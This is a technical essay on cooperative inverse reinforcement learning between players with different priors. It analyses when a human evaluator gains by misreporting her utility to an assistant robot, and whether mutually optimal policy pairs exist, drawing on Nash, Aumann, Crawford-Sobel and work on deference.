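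The post's author agreed that the agent's policy is optimal given its beliefs about how the evaluator produces rewards, but that her way of producing them is not optimal given the agent's policy. The author was also "skeptical that in a general CIRL game, there exists policy pair" for the two players "such that each is optimal with respect to true beliefs about the other's policy". The author didn't think this was a big problem, and advised human evaluators to report their utility honestly anyway.

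Suppose the woman wants her coffee to come from farms that pay their workers well, and a new brand is labelled as coming from such farms. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance the label is accurate. Her robot thinks the chance is 30 per cent, and nothing either of them will see in the kitchen can show whether it is accurate. A cup of the new brand is worth $\theta$ to her if the label is accurate and nothing if it isn't, while a cup of her usual brand is worth 5. Only she knows $\theta$, which lies between 0 and 20.

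By her own beliefs, the new brand is worth $0.8\theta$, so she wants it whenever $\theta$ is above 6.25. A robot that knew $\theta$ would value the new brand at $0.3\theta$, and would serve it only if $\theta$ were above about 16.7. Between those two figures they disagree about what to do, even though they have the same utility function. If $\theta$ is 10 and the robot believes whatever she tells it, she faces this choice:

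| She reports | Robot serves | Expected utility by her beliefs | Expected utility by the robot's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Usual brand | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | New brand | 8 | 3 |

She expects to do better by exaggerating. The robot would object if it knew, because it would think her exaggeration had led it to serve her worse coffee.

Under the scheme in the post, she enters rewards instead of stating $\theta$, but she can achieve the same thing. Suppose the robot tries the new brand for a few weeks. An honest evaluator would enter 10 on about four mornings in five and 0 on the rest, from which the robot could learn that $\theta$ is 10 and that she gives the label an 80 per cent chance. If she enters 20 on two mornings in five and 0 on the rest, her average reward is still 8, but the robot wrongly concludes that she values fairly paid coffee at 20 and gives the label only a 40 per cent chance.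 It then serves the new brand.

As the post describes the robot, it has no way to detect that she is misleading it. It considers every computable prior and utility function that she might have, but it always assumes that she bases her rewards on her beliefs in the prescribed way. So when she misleads it, it can only conclude that she has unusual values or beliefs.

Her incentive to misreport depends on the two still disagreeing after the robot learns her prior. The post lets the agent's beliefs about the world change when it learns the evaluator's prior, so the robot might treat her confidence as evidence about the label. If learning that she is 80 per cent confident raised the robot's own confidence from 30 per cent to more than 50, it would serve the new brand after an honest report of 10, and she would gain nothing by exaggerating.

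### What follows about mutually optimal pairs

The argument shows that honest reporting, together with the agent's best response to it, is not always a mutually optimal pair. Write $\pi_E^{\text{honest}}$ for her honest policy, and $\mathrm{br}_A$ and $\mathrm{br}_E$ for a best response by the agent and by the evaluator, each by that player's own beliefs. When their priors differ, there are games in which

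$$\mathrm{br}_E(\mathrm{br}_A(\pi_E^{\text{honest}})) \ne \pi_E^{\text{honest}}.$$

This doesn't happen in every such game. If the robot gave the label a 75 per cent chance and $\theta$ were always either 2 or 18, the two would want the same brand in both cases, and she could safely tell the truth.

The result resembles Theorem 3 of the 2016 paper, on expert demonstrations, but has a different cause. In the office-supplies game, the evaluator departs from the expert demonstration because she has so few signals. If she could tell the robot $\theta$ exactly without giving anything up, she would have no reason to do anything else, because a robot with her utility function and beliefs would do what she wanted. In the coffee example, she can tell the robot $\theta$ exactly but prefers not to, because it would act on beliefs that differ from hers.

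The argument also rules out a second pair, in which she exaggerates and the robot keeps believing her. Suppose $\theta$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 and she reports 20 whenever it is above 6.25. A robot that knew her policy would infer from a report of 20 that $\theta$ averages about 13.1, value the new brand at about 3.9, and serve the usual one. The trusting robot is therefore not optimal given a true belief about her policy.

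Someone might suspect that no pair would work, because each player seems to have a reason to respond to the other's latest change. Once the robot distrusts a report of 20, the evaluator can report 19, if the robot still believes that number. Once it distrusts 19 as well, she can try 18.

But this doesn't prove that no mutually optimal pair exists. A proof would have to show that in every possible pair at least one player could gain by changing alone, and the exchange covers only pairs in which the agent trusts the evaluator. The office-supplies game has several stable pairs even though its most obvious pair is unstable. Even a chain of best responses that never settled wouldn't prove it, since matching pennies produces such a chain and still has an equilibrium.

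The doubt is about "a general CIRL game", but it is false for any standard game that meets the conditions of the existence proof. The players in such a game share a prior, so the commenter's reason for misreporting cannot arise. The doubt is more plausible for games like the one in the post, where the priors may differ and the world has infinitely many possible states, so that neither the shared value $V$ nor the simple counting argument is available. For those games, the doubt is a conjecture. The exchange gives a good reason to expect dishonesty, but no proof that dishonesty prevents the players from reaching a stable pair.

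## The view that honest reporting makes equilibrium unnecessary

*Not Deceiving the Evaluator* advises the human evaluator to report utility honestly because she shouldn't assume that she knows something the AI doesn't. If she follows this advice, the agent can serve her well whether or not her policy is a best response to its own. And if she has no better information than the agent, honesty may be her best policy anyway.

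### One true belief is enough for the agent

Suppose the evaluator simply decides to be honest, and the agent correctly believes that she is. Her policy is then a fixed fact about the agent's surroundings, like the time the kettle takes to boil. The agent has to solve

$$\max_{\pi_A} V_A(\pi_E^{\text{honest}}, \pi_A),$$

which leaves only one policy to choose. *AssistanceZero* uses the name "assistance POMDP" for this problem and credits a 2020 paper with the proof that it is an ordinary one-player problem. The hidden state includes $\theta$, and whatever the evaluator does is evidence about it.

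This matters most for the agent in the 2019 post, because the usual proof that a best pair exists doesn't cover its game. Suppose the agent has finitely many actions and utility is bounded. The post fixes a last step, and after any history leading up to that step, one of the agent's actions has the highest expected utility. Knowing what it would do then, the agent can find its best action one step earlier, and so on back to the start. This works whether or not her rewards are the best ones for her to enter, so the agent has an optimal policy even if the game has no equilibrium.

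Finding that policy can still be hard. In the *AssistanceZero* experiments, PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, failed to produce a good assistant even for a fixed model of a human. The researchers attributed this to the noisy reward signal PPO learns from. Their own method worked better. It learns to predict $\theta$ and the human's next actions, and uses those predictions to search ahead.

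The agent's policy is also only as good as its belief about the evaluator's policy. The post concedes that people won't produce rewards in the way the agent expects, because they would have to write down their utility functions and draw samples from their own beliefs, so even an evaluator who tries to be honest will at best approximate what the agent expects.

So honest reporting can give the agent an optimal policy without an equilibrium. But the doubt was whether both players could be optimal, and that requires honest reporting to be the evaluator's best response too.

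### Telling the truth to an agent that shares her prior

We can extend the standard game, with its common prior, by letting the evaluator name any value of $\theta$ before play begins. Doing so takes no time and changes only what the agent believes. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) uses a similar model, a "communicative" game in which the human's actions don't affect how the state changes.

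Let $W(\rho;\theta)$ be the utility that both players expect if the agent follows plan $\rho$ and the parameter is $\theta$. An agent that believes the report $\hat\theta$ picks the plan $\rho(\hat\theta)$ that is best for $\hat\theta$. If the true value is $\theta$, then

$$W(\rho(\theta);\theta) = \max_{\rho} W(\rho;\theta) \ge W(\rho(\hat\theta);\theta).$$

The left side is what she gets by telling the truth, and the right side is what she gets by reporting $\hat\theta$. She can't gain by lying, because a lie makes the agent optimize for the wrong parameter. The notation of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues gives another way to see it. They write the reward in a single round as

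$$r(\pi_H(\theta),\, \pi_A(\pi_H(\theta));\, \theta),$$

where $H$ is the human and $A$ the assistant. A lie changes her message and the assistant's reply to it, but not the $\theta$ after the semicolon, which determines how good the result is for her.

In the coffee example, suppose she and the robot both think there is an 80 per cent chance that the new brand's label is accurate. The robot then serves the new brand after any report above 6.25. If $\theta$ is 4, an honest report gets her the usual brand, worth 5, while a report of 20 gets her the new one, worth 3.2. If $\theta$ is 10, both reports get her the new brand, so the lie makes no difference.

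Believing an honest evaluator is also the agent's best response, so the two policies are mutually optimal. No other pair of policies can do better, because this pair already produces the best plan for the true $\theta$.

The proof fails if the evaluator must give up reward to report, as in the office-supplies game, where she can communicate only by making items. It also fails if the agent doesn't believe her. If she sends random reports and the agent ignores them, neither can gain by changing alone, so their strategies are still mutually optimal, even though the reports convey no information. A rule of honesty has a practical advantage over a proof that some good pair of strategies exists. When reporting doesn't reduce reward, many codes work equally well, and two players who both use words in their ordinary sense don't have to guess which code the other has chosen.

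An honest report may also arrive late. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* includes a game in which the assistant has to act for some time before it learns the true reward function. Its best policy balances the reward it currently expects against its ability to pursue whatever goal the human turns out to have. A robot that will learn at eight o'clock whether the human wants tea or coffee can boil water beforehand, but it shouldn't brew the last of the coffee. The researchers admit that it is simplistic to model the human as eventually revealing everything.

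### Deferring to the agent's probabilities

When the priors differ, she may gain by exaggerating, as she did when she gave the label an 80 per cent chance and the robot gave it 30. But it is unclear why she trusts her own estimate over the robot's. If she regards the robot as the expert, she should revise her estimate when she learns the robot's.

Philosophers call the simplest version of this idea Reflection. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, state it as a rule for adopting an expert's opinions. With $q$ for her probabilities and $P$ for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be, the rule is

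$$q(\,\cdot \mid P = p) = p.$$

If she follows this rule, honesty is her best policy. Let $\rho_p$ be the plan that an agent with probabilities $p$ chooses after an honest report, and let $\rho'$ be any other plan. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[U(\rho_p) \mid P = p] = \mathbb{E}_p[U(\rho_p)] \ge \mathbb{E}_p[U(\rho')] = \mathbb{E}_q[U(\rho') \mid P = p].$$

The two equalities hold because she defers, and the inequality holds because the agent picks the plan it expects to be best. The argument works for every $p$, so she doesn't need to know the agent's probabilities before she reports. In the coffee example with $\theta = 10$, she expected to gain 3 by exaggerating. Once she accepts the robot's probability of 30 per cent, the new brand is worth only 3 to her, and exaggerating would lose her 2.

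The players therefore don't have to start with the same beliefs, provided that she comes to share the agent's. But they can't both defer to each other. If she adopted the robot's original 30 per cent while the robot adopted her original 80, they would have swapped opinions and would still disagree. The agent in the post may revise its beliefs when it learns her prior, so she needs to defer to the probabilities it holds after that revision.

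Reflection also fails when the expert is "modest", meaning that it isn't certain its own opinions are the expert ones. A robot might give the label a 30 per cent chance without being sure that its evidence supports that number. If the human learns that the expert's probabilities are $p$, she is certain of that fact, but a modest $p$ gives it a probability below 1. So she can't have adopted $p$ completely.

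A common repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if it learned what its own opinions were. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak, using a counterexample with two possibilities in which the expert always gives 80 per cent to the false one. Someone with no view either way can satisfy the repaired rule, even though this expert would lose every even-odds bet it made for her.

### A weaker kind of trust

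The alternative that Dorst and colleagues propose is about decisions. She defers to an expert if, whatever the decision, she would rather have it made with the expert's probabilities and her own utilities than choose an option herself. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. For finitely many possibilities, they prove it equivalent to a condition they call "total trust":

$$\mathbb{E}_q[X \mid \mathbb{E}_P(X) \ge t\,] \ge t \quad \text{for every quantity } X \text{ and threshold } t.$$

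If she learns that the expert's estimate of something is at least $t$, her own estimate becomes at least $t$. This condition is also equivalent to her expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as hers, on any reasonable measure of accuracy. It is close to the 2019 author's advice not to assume that she knows better.

Total trust does give the human a reason to be honest, because an honest report lets the agent decide using her true utilities. She expects this to turn out at least as well as any single option she could pick in advance, so she has no reason to tell a lie so extreme that the agent would do the same thing whatever it believed. But total trust doesn't rule out a gain from a smaller lie that leaves the decision to the agent and only shifts how confident it must be before it acts.

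An example from *Local Trust*, a forum post about the paper, can be adapted to show this. A weather forecaster is slightly overconfident: when she gives rain a 75 per cent chance, you should give it 70. You can still totally trust her about rain. Suppose the woman in the kitchen sees her robot's opinion of the label in the same way, and $\theta$ is 7. She doesn't yet know what the robot will conclude. The robot will serve the new brand if its probability times her report is more than 5, the value of the usual brand.

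| Robot's probability that the label is accurate | Chance that the robot concludes this | Her probability once she knows | Robot serves if she reports 7 | Robot serves if she reports 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% | New brand | New brand |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% | New brand | Usual brand |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% | Usual brand | Usual brand |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% | Usual brand | Usual brand |

By her own beliefs, honestly reporting 7 is worth 5.10 on average, which is more than always having the usual brand (5) or always having the new one (2.80). But falsely reporting 6 is worth more, 5.13, because it corrects for the robot's overconfidence in the second row.

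The gain is tiny here. It would disappear if she totally trusted the robot on every question and the robot were certain of its own expertise, because total trust would then be the same as Reflection. With a modest expert, the gain can be large. In another example from Dorst and colleagues, she thinks that $a$ and $b$ are equally likely. The expert gives $a$ a 90 per cent chance if $a$ is true, and gives $b$ an 80 per cent chance if $b$ is true. It always gives the truth the higher probability, so she totally trusts it.

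Suppose some action would gain her 1 if $a$ is true and lose her 20 if $b$ is true. After an honest report, the agent never takes the action, because even when $a$ is true it expects a loss of 1.1. If she claims that she would lose only 5 if $b$ is true, the agent acts exactly when $a$ is true, and she expects to gain 0.5. The false report helps because she can infer more from the agent's opinion than the agent does. Telling the agent what she can infer would be better still, but she can't do that by reporting her utility.

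Reflection is thus enough to make honesty her best policy. Total trust supports only the weaker advice that she should report honestly rather than force a particular outcome.

### Facts that a report of utility leaves out

Sometimes she has a good reason not to defer. Suppose that she and the robot both gave the label a 30 per cent chance at first, but she has since visited one of the farms and raised her figure to 80 per cent. The robot would have done the same if it had seen what she saw. If $\theta$ is 10 and she reports 10, the robot values the new brand at 3 and serves the usual one. If she reports 20, it values the new brand at 6 and serves that. This time the robot would approve of the result if it knew what she knew.

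The standard game excludes this case because $\theta$ is the evaluator's only private information. In the 2019 post, both players see the same observations once the game begins, but the author described a human's prior as the product of a lifetime of earlier observations, which could include the visit to the farm.

The natural reply is that she should honestly report more than her utility. If $e$ is her private evidence and she can report it along with $\theta$, the proof for a common prior still works, with the pair $(\theta, e)$ in place of $\theta$. A single number may even be enough. She could report what a cup of the new brand is worth to her given everything she knows, which is 8, and the robot could compare that with 5. The rewards in the post already carry some of this information, because they depend on her beliefs as well as her preferences. But the robot still has to judge how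 much her confidence should count as evidence.

Honest feedback doesn't always contain enough information to determine what a person values. *Challenges with Partial Observability of Human Evaluators in Reward Learning* (2024) examines a common training method in which a person compares examples of an AI system's behaviour and the system learns what she values from her choices. In the cases the paper considers, she sees only part of what happened. If the system has a model of how she forms beliefs about the rest, the model sometimes removes all ambiguity about what she values, and small errors in it do little damage. In other cases, even with a correct model, her honest answers fit more than one account of what she values.

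### The hypothesis that fits every reward

An extreme case of this ambiguity is the rival utility function from the 2019 exchange, which scores states by the reward she would enter on seeing what they produce. Her uncertainty about the state can't expose the rival, as one participant explained, because it depends only on the observations, and she always has those. Call her true utility function $u$ and the rival $v$. After a history $h$, Bayes' rule gives

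$$\frac{P(v \mid h)}{P(u \mid h)} = \frac{P(h \mid v)}{P(h \mid u)} \cdot \frac{P(v)}{P(u)}.$$

If $u$ and $v$ predict her rewards equally well, the first factor on the right is 1, so the agent's relative confidence in the two functions does not change, however many honest rewards she enters.

By a rough count, starting the agent with a preference for simpler hypotheses would not help much, because $v$ takes little more to describe than the intended hypothesis. Both require her utility function and her prior. Describing $v$ also requires the rule by which she turns these into rewards, but the agent assumes that rule from the start.

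In defence of the advice, lying wouldn't help either, since $v$ matches whatever rewards she enters. The problem is that she can communicate only through rewards. If she could state her utility function directly, as in the proof for a common prior, an agent that believed her would rule out $v$ at once. But the agent learns from rewards only how she scores the histories that actually occur, and $u$ and $v$ differ only where she is mistaken about what happened. She can't point out those cases, because she doesn't know that she is mistaken. So she can't use rewards to tell the agent that she cares about the coffee and not about the number she types.

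### An honest evaluator and her exact opposite

So far the agent has simply believed that she is honest. It couldn't establish this just by watching her, because Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone doesn't determine what a person wants. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a "planner" $f$, which includes all her biases and turns $R$ into her policy $f(R)$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the same policy. So even an agent that knows exactly how she would act in every situation can't rule out any reward function.

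Their most relevant example reverses both parts. Define $-f$ as the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that $(-f)(R) = f(-R)$. Then

$$(-f)(-R) = f(R).$$

Someone who pursues what she wants acts exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always works against herself. Reports are ambiguous in the same way, since a woman who loves coffee and says so makes the same statements as a woman who hates coffee and always says the reverse of what she feels. Asking each woman whether she is honest doesn't help, because both will say yes.

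Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes very little extra code, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that she wants only to perform exactly the actions she performs. These results assume a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible explanation is much more complex, citing how hard it is to describe human biases precisely.

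The advice can still work despite this result, because the agent doesn't have to discover that the evaluator is honest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs "normative assumptions", which it can't get from observation. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what someone else wants. One normative assumption can be that the evaluator reports her utility honestly. A designer can build this into the agent, and the evaluator can make it true by following the advice. The agent then has a true belief about her policy, which is all the one-player argument requires. But the agent won't notice if the belief is false.

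Even if the robot correctly assumes that the woman is honest, it is left with some uncertainty about what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values can change with details as trivial as question order. Suppose the woman puts $\theta$ at 8 if the robot asks about price before farm wages, and at 12 if it asks in the reverse order. Both reports are honest, since each states her utility as she judges it at the time. But a robot that gives the label an even chance would serve her the usual brand after the first report and the new brand after the second.

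## Different beliefs about the world: which equilibria remain

When the evaluator and the agent have different priors, the usual proof that a mutually optimal pair of policies exists no longer works, and honest reporting may not produce such a pair either. One can still exist, depending on what the evaluator's actions affect, whether the players may randomize, and whether the game is finite.

### Reports that change nothing

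In some games, the evaluator can only make reports, which have no direct effect except on what the agent believes. With a common prior, such a game has a mutually optimal pair of strategies in which her reports convey no information and the agent ignores them. These strategies remain mutually optimal however much the priors differ, because the agent loses nothing by ignoring uninformative reports and the evaluator can't influence an agent that ignores her.

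This settles the 2019 doubt, taken literally, for the game that prompted it. In *Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, the evaluator acts only by entering rewards, and these affect nothing but the agent's beliefs. Suppose she enters 0 at every step and the agent knows she will. If the agent has finitely many actions and utility is bounded, it has a best plan that depends only on its observations. Each player is then optimal given a true belief about the other's policy.

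The pair is useless because the agent never finds out whether she likes coffee. Someone who shares the doubt could reasonably ask instead whether the game has an *informative* pair, which is a much better question.

The construction also fails when her actions affect the payoff directly. If the agent ignored her in the office-supplies game, she would make the items she preferred. The agent could then learn her preferences from those items, so ignoring her would no longer be optimal.

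### One utility function, opposite aims

Suppose the evaluator and the agent each press a left or right button at the same time. The world is in one of two states, and neither player can see which. Each player earns 1 if they press the same button in state 1 or different buttons in state 2. Otherwise they earn nothing. The evaluator gives state 1 a probability of 0.9, and the agent gives it 0.1.

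If they match with probability $m$, their expected utilities are

$$V_E = 0.9m + 0.1(1-m) = 0.1 + 0.8m,$$
$$V_A = 0.1m + 0.9(1-m) = 0.9 - 0.8m.$$

The two players' expected utilities always add up to 1, so whatever one expects to gain, the other expects to lose. They have the same utility function, but the human wants to match and the agent wants to mismatch, so they are again playing matching pennies.

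As in that game, no pair of deterministic policies is mutually optimal. The doubt that both players can be optimal is therefore partly right. When priors differ, even a tiny game may have no mutually optimal deterministic pair, although a finite game with a common prior always has one.

The players can reach a stable pair of policies by randomizing. If both press each button half the time, they match half the time, and neither can change that alone. No other pair of policies is stable. If the agent favoured the left button even slightly, the human would always press left, and then the agent would do better by always pressing right. Each player expects to earn 0.5 from the stable pair, but neither gains by keeping the odds even, since every policy earns the same against a partner who randomizes this way.

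The order of play matters too. If she presses first and the agent sees which button she pressed, the agent can always press the other one. She then expects 0.1 whichever button she presses, so the pair of strategies is stable without any randomness.

### Nash's theorem

Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that a game has an equilibrium whenever each player has finitely many deterministic policies and may randomize among them. The proof allows each player to have its own payoffs, whether these differ because the players want different things or because they believe different things.

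A CIRL game meets the condition if it has finitely many states, actions and values of $\theta$ and lasts a fixed number of steps. Number her deterministic policies $i$ and the agent's $j$. Each combination has a value $V_E(i,j)$ by her prior and a value $V_A(i,j)$ by the agent's. If she picks policy $i$ with probability $x_i$ and the agent picks policy $j$ with probability $y_j$, she expects

$$\sum_i \sum_j x_i\, y_j\, V_E(i,j),$$

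and the agent expects the same sum with $V_A$ in place of $V_E$.

Nash matched each pair of randomized policies with all the pairs in which each player's policy is a best response to the other player's policy in the original pair. Because the sum is linear in a player's own probabilities, any blend of two best responses is also a best response. The sum is also continuous, so if a series of pairs approaches a limit and their best responses approach a limit too, the second limit is a best response to the first. Shizuo Kakutani's theorem implies that under these conditions some pair must be among its own best responses, which makes it an equilibrium.

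The doubt is therefore unfounded for every finite game in which the players may randomize, whatever their priors. But the theorem doesn't show that the equilibrium is good. Nash observed that all equilibria of a two-player game with strictly opposed interests have the same expected payoffs, as in the button game, but that payoffs can differ between equilibria in other games.

### Games with infinitely many possibilities

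A later generalization of Nash's theorem covers games that go on forever, if the sets of states, actions and parameters are finite and the discount factor is below 1. Discounting provides the continuity that the proof needs.

The problem is harder when $\theta$ can take infinitely many values. Most of economists' existence theorems for games with private information assume a common prior. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, replace that assumption with a weaker one called absolute continuity of beliefs. A player's "type" is everything that the player privately knows. The condition requires a single probability distribution under which the players' types and the unknown state are all independent, and every player, whatever their type, must give zero probability to any event that has zero probability under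 that distribution. Kojevnikov and Song prove that equilibria exist in a broad class of games that satisfy this condition.

The condition always holds if each player's types can be listed one after another, even if the list is infinite. Computable utility functions and computable priors can be listed this way, so this covers the evaluator's types in the 2019 post. The condition can also hold for a continuum of types. In one of Kojevnikov and Song's examples, each player's type is a real number and each player has a bell-shaped belief about the other's. If the two beliefs have different spreads, no common prior could have produced them, but the condition still holds.

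The condition fails when two players see the same continuously varying signal, such as the exact temperature of the kitchen. Each is then certain that the other saw the same number, and no single distribution can give every number in a continuum a positive probability. Such a game may still have an equilibrium, since the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

Some infinite games lack an equilibrium, at least in a practical sense. Simon and Tomkowicz (2017), in *A Bayesian Game without ε-equilibria*, constructed a game with three players, two actions each and a continuum of possible states. Its payoffs run into the hundreds, yet in every combination of measurable strategies, at least one player could gain more than 1/1000 by changing strategy alone. A measurable strategy is one regular enough for expected payoffs to be calculated. The game has equilibria in non-measurable strategies,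 but their expected payoffs can't be calculated.

The failure in that game comes from the intricate way the players' information overlaps. It doesn't come from disagreement about the world, because the players have a common prior, though their payoffs differ. An evaluator and an agent with different priors can have problems even in simple games, where they have an equilibrium but it may be worse for both of them than honesty.

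### The old coffee machine

Suppose the woman has an old coffee machine that her robot could clean with a strong chemical. If the machine is sound, cleaning it is worth 1 to her. If it has a hidden crack, the chemical will destroy it, which is worth $-L$, where $L$ is how much she would mind losing it. Leaving the machine alone is worth 0. She puts the chance that it is sound at 20 per cent, and the robot puts it at 80 per cent. Only she knows $L$, which corresponds to $\theta$. She can tell the robot any value of $L$ before it decides whether to clean the machine.

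Cleaning is worth $0.2 - 0.8L$ by her beliefs and $0.8 - 0.2L$ by the robot's. She wants it only if $L$ is below 0.25, while the robot favours it whenever $L$ is below 4, so they disagree when $L$ is between 0.25 and 4.

Let $L$ be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 6, which both players know. If she reports honestly and the robot believes her, it cleans the machine whenever $L$ is below 4. Her expected utility before she learns $L$ is

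$$\frac{1}{6}\int_0^4 (0.2 - 0.8L)\,dL = -\frac{5.6}{6} \approx -0.93,$$

while the robot, using its own probabilities, expects about 0.27. If the robot still believed her, she would do better to report a figure above 4 whenever $L$ was above 0.25.

| Arrangement | Robot cleans the machine | Value by her beliefs | Value by the robot's beliefs | Mutually optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is honest and the robot believes her | If $L$ is below 4 | −0.93 | 0.27 | No |
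| She exaggerates and the robot believes her | If $L$ is below 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.03 | No |
| The robot ignores her | Always | −2.20 | 0.20 | Yes |

The last row is the only outcome that any mutually optimal pair can produce. Suppose that one report made the robot less likely to clean the machine than another. She would send the more cautious report whenever $L$ was above 0.25. A robot that knew her policy could infer from this report only that $L$ was between 0.25 and 6, with an average of about 3.1. That is below 4, so the robot would clean the machine anyway. Her reports therefore can't change what the robot does, and it acts on the overall average of 3.

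Both players would prefer honesty to this equilibrium. When $L$ is above 4, which happens a third of the time, they agree that the robot should leave the machine alone. In equilibrium the robot cleans it anyway, because she says the same thing then as when they disagree.

The earlier example about fairly paid coffee works the same way. When $\theta$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, the robot always serves the usual brand in equilibrium, and both players value that at 5. If the human were honest and the robot believed her, the result would be worth about 6.6 by her beliefs and 5.1 by the robot's. So the restated doubt, about informative pairs, is correct for some simple games.

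### A wider range of losses

Now let $L$ be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and leave everything else unchanged. There is now an informative pair in which she says "go" if $L$ is below 0.25 and "stop" otherwise, and the robot does as she says. After "stop", the robot knows that $L$ is between 0.25 and 10, with an average of about 5.1. That is above 4, so the robot too prefers to leave the machine alone. After "go", it prefers to clean.

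| Arrangement | Value by her beliefs | Value by the robot's beliefs | Mutually optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is honest and the robot believes her | −0.56 | 0.16 | No |
| She says "go" or "stop" and the robot obeys | 0.0025 | 0.019 | Yes |
| The robot ignores her and never cleans | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The range of $L$ matters because she says "stop" in nearly every case, so the robot learns almost nothing about $L$ from hearing it. The robot is fairly sure the machine is sound, so it obeys only if the average loss across those cases is large enough. If $L$ can be at most $R$, the average after "stop" is $(0.25 + R)/2$, which exceeds 4 when $R$ is above 7.75. With a wide enough range, the robot obeys even when only she wants to leave the machine alone, because it can't tell those cases from the many in which they both do.

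The robot knows exactly what "go" and "stop" mean, so neither is a lie here, but it learns much less from them than it would from an honest figure. If she reported $L$ exactly and the robot believed her, it would clean the machine whenever $L$ was between 0.25 and 4, and she wants to prevent that.

Economists have studied this kind of vagueness since Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). The paper models a sender who knows a number and a receiver who acts on what the sender says, where the two have different preferences. In every equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the range of possible numbers into parts and says only which part contains the true one. In the coffee-machine game, "go" and "stop" divide the range at 0.25. There can never be more than two parts in this game, because she only wants to make cleaning as likely or as unlikely as possible.

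Under further assumptions, Crawford and Sobel found that both players prefer the equilibrium with the most parts before the sender learns the number, and that if they coordinate on it, the receiver does better when the players' preferences are more similar. In the coffee-machine game the players have the same preferences but different beliefs, and bringing those beliefs closer together has a similar effect. Suppose $L$ is again at most 6, but the robot gives the machine a 75 per cent chance of being sound instead of an 80 per cent chance. It now favours cleaning only if $L$ is below 3. From "stop" it infers an average of 3.1, which is just high enough for it to obey her.

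### What a binding promise would be worth

The case for reporting honestly is quite different in the two versions of the game. In the version where $L$ is at most 6, if she could commit to honesty before learning $L$, and the robot knew it, she would expect to gain about 1.27 over the equilibrium and the robot about 0.07. She therefore has a reason to make this commitment even if she remains convinced that the machine is cracked and doesn't think the robot knows better.

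She may have a reason to break her promise to report honestly once she knows $L$. If $L$ turns out to be 2, an honest report will lead the robot to clean the machine, which she expects to leave her 1.4 worse off on average. She could prevent that by exaggerating one number. The robot therefore has no reason to believe the promise unless it still binds her after she knows $L$.

When $L$ can be as high as 10, she wouldn't want to make the promise, because by her own beliefs it would take her from 0.0025 to −0.56, although the robot would gain. She would need some other reason to be honest, such as deferring to the robot's opinion of the machine.

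Even when a promise helps, complete honesty may not be the best promise. With $L$ at most 6, she could promise to say "stop" whenever $L$ was above a threshold of 2, or very slightly more, and "go" otherwise. The average $L$ after "stop" would then be just over 4, so the robot would obey. Her expected payoff would be about −0.2, compared with −0.93 under complete honesty. The robot's would be 0.2, about what it gets by ignoring her. She would still have to resist saying "stop" when $L$ was between 0.25 and 2.

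A person who can prove what she says doesn't need to promise to be honest. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes the approach of Crawford and Sobel from another in which people can withhold information but can't lie, because others can check what they say. Suppose $L$ is the price of a replacement, and she can either show the robot the bill or keep quiet. She shows it whenever $L$ is above 4, and the robot leaves the machine alone. When she keeps quiet, the robot infers that $L$ is below 4 and cleans it. Neither player can gain by changing alone, and the robot does what it would have done after an honest report. However, few people can prove how much they care about something.

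### Can rational players keep different priors?

All these difficulties arise because she assigns a 20 per cent probability to the machine being sound, while the robot assigns 80 per cent. Would they still disagree if they had a common prior and talked openly?

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that it would not. If two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Call the event $A$, and let $K$ be the narrowest fact that is common knowledge between the woman and her robot. $K$ covers several different things that she might privately know. In every one of those cases she gives $A$ the same probability $q_E$, because her probability is common knowledge. Averaging over the cases gives

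$$P(A \mid K) = q_E.$$

The same argument for the robot gives $P(A \mid K) = q_A$, so $q_E = q_A$. If the players have different priors $P_E$ and $P_A$, the argument gives only $P_E(A \mid K) = q_E$ and $P_A(A \mid K) = q_A$, and $q_E$ and $q_A$ can be as far apart as you like.

Aumann illustrated this with a coin whose bias is unknown. Two people who think every bias equally likely each toss it once in private. One gets heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each may have tossed the coin several times, and neither knows how many tosses the other made, one exchange might not be enough. But if they keep announcing their revised figures, they eventually agree.

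The theorem needs more than each person knowing the other's number. Aumann gave an example with four equally likely states in which one person gives an event a probability of 1/2, the other gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's number. They can still disagree because the person who says 1/3 isn't sure that the other knows that number.

Economists have argued for decades about whether rational people must have a common prior. John Harsanyi held that people with the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann admitted that his own theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. He didn't think such disagreement was conclusive evidence, because each person may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning.

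Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person. The same question applies to CIRL, which lets the evaluator alone determine her utility but gives both players the same probabilities. If she also determined her own probabilities, the robot could serve her by using them in place of its own. Both players would then rank every pair of policies the same way, and a finite game would again have a best pair. But the robot would have to leave the machine dirty because of a crack that it considered unlikely.

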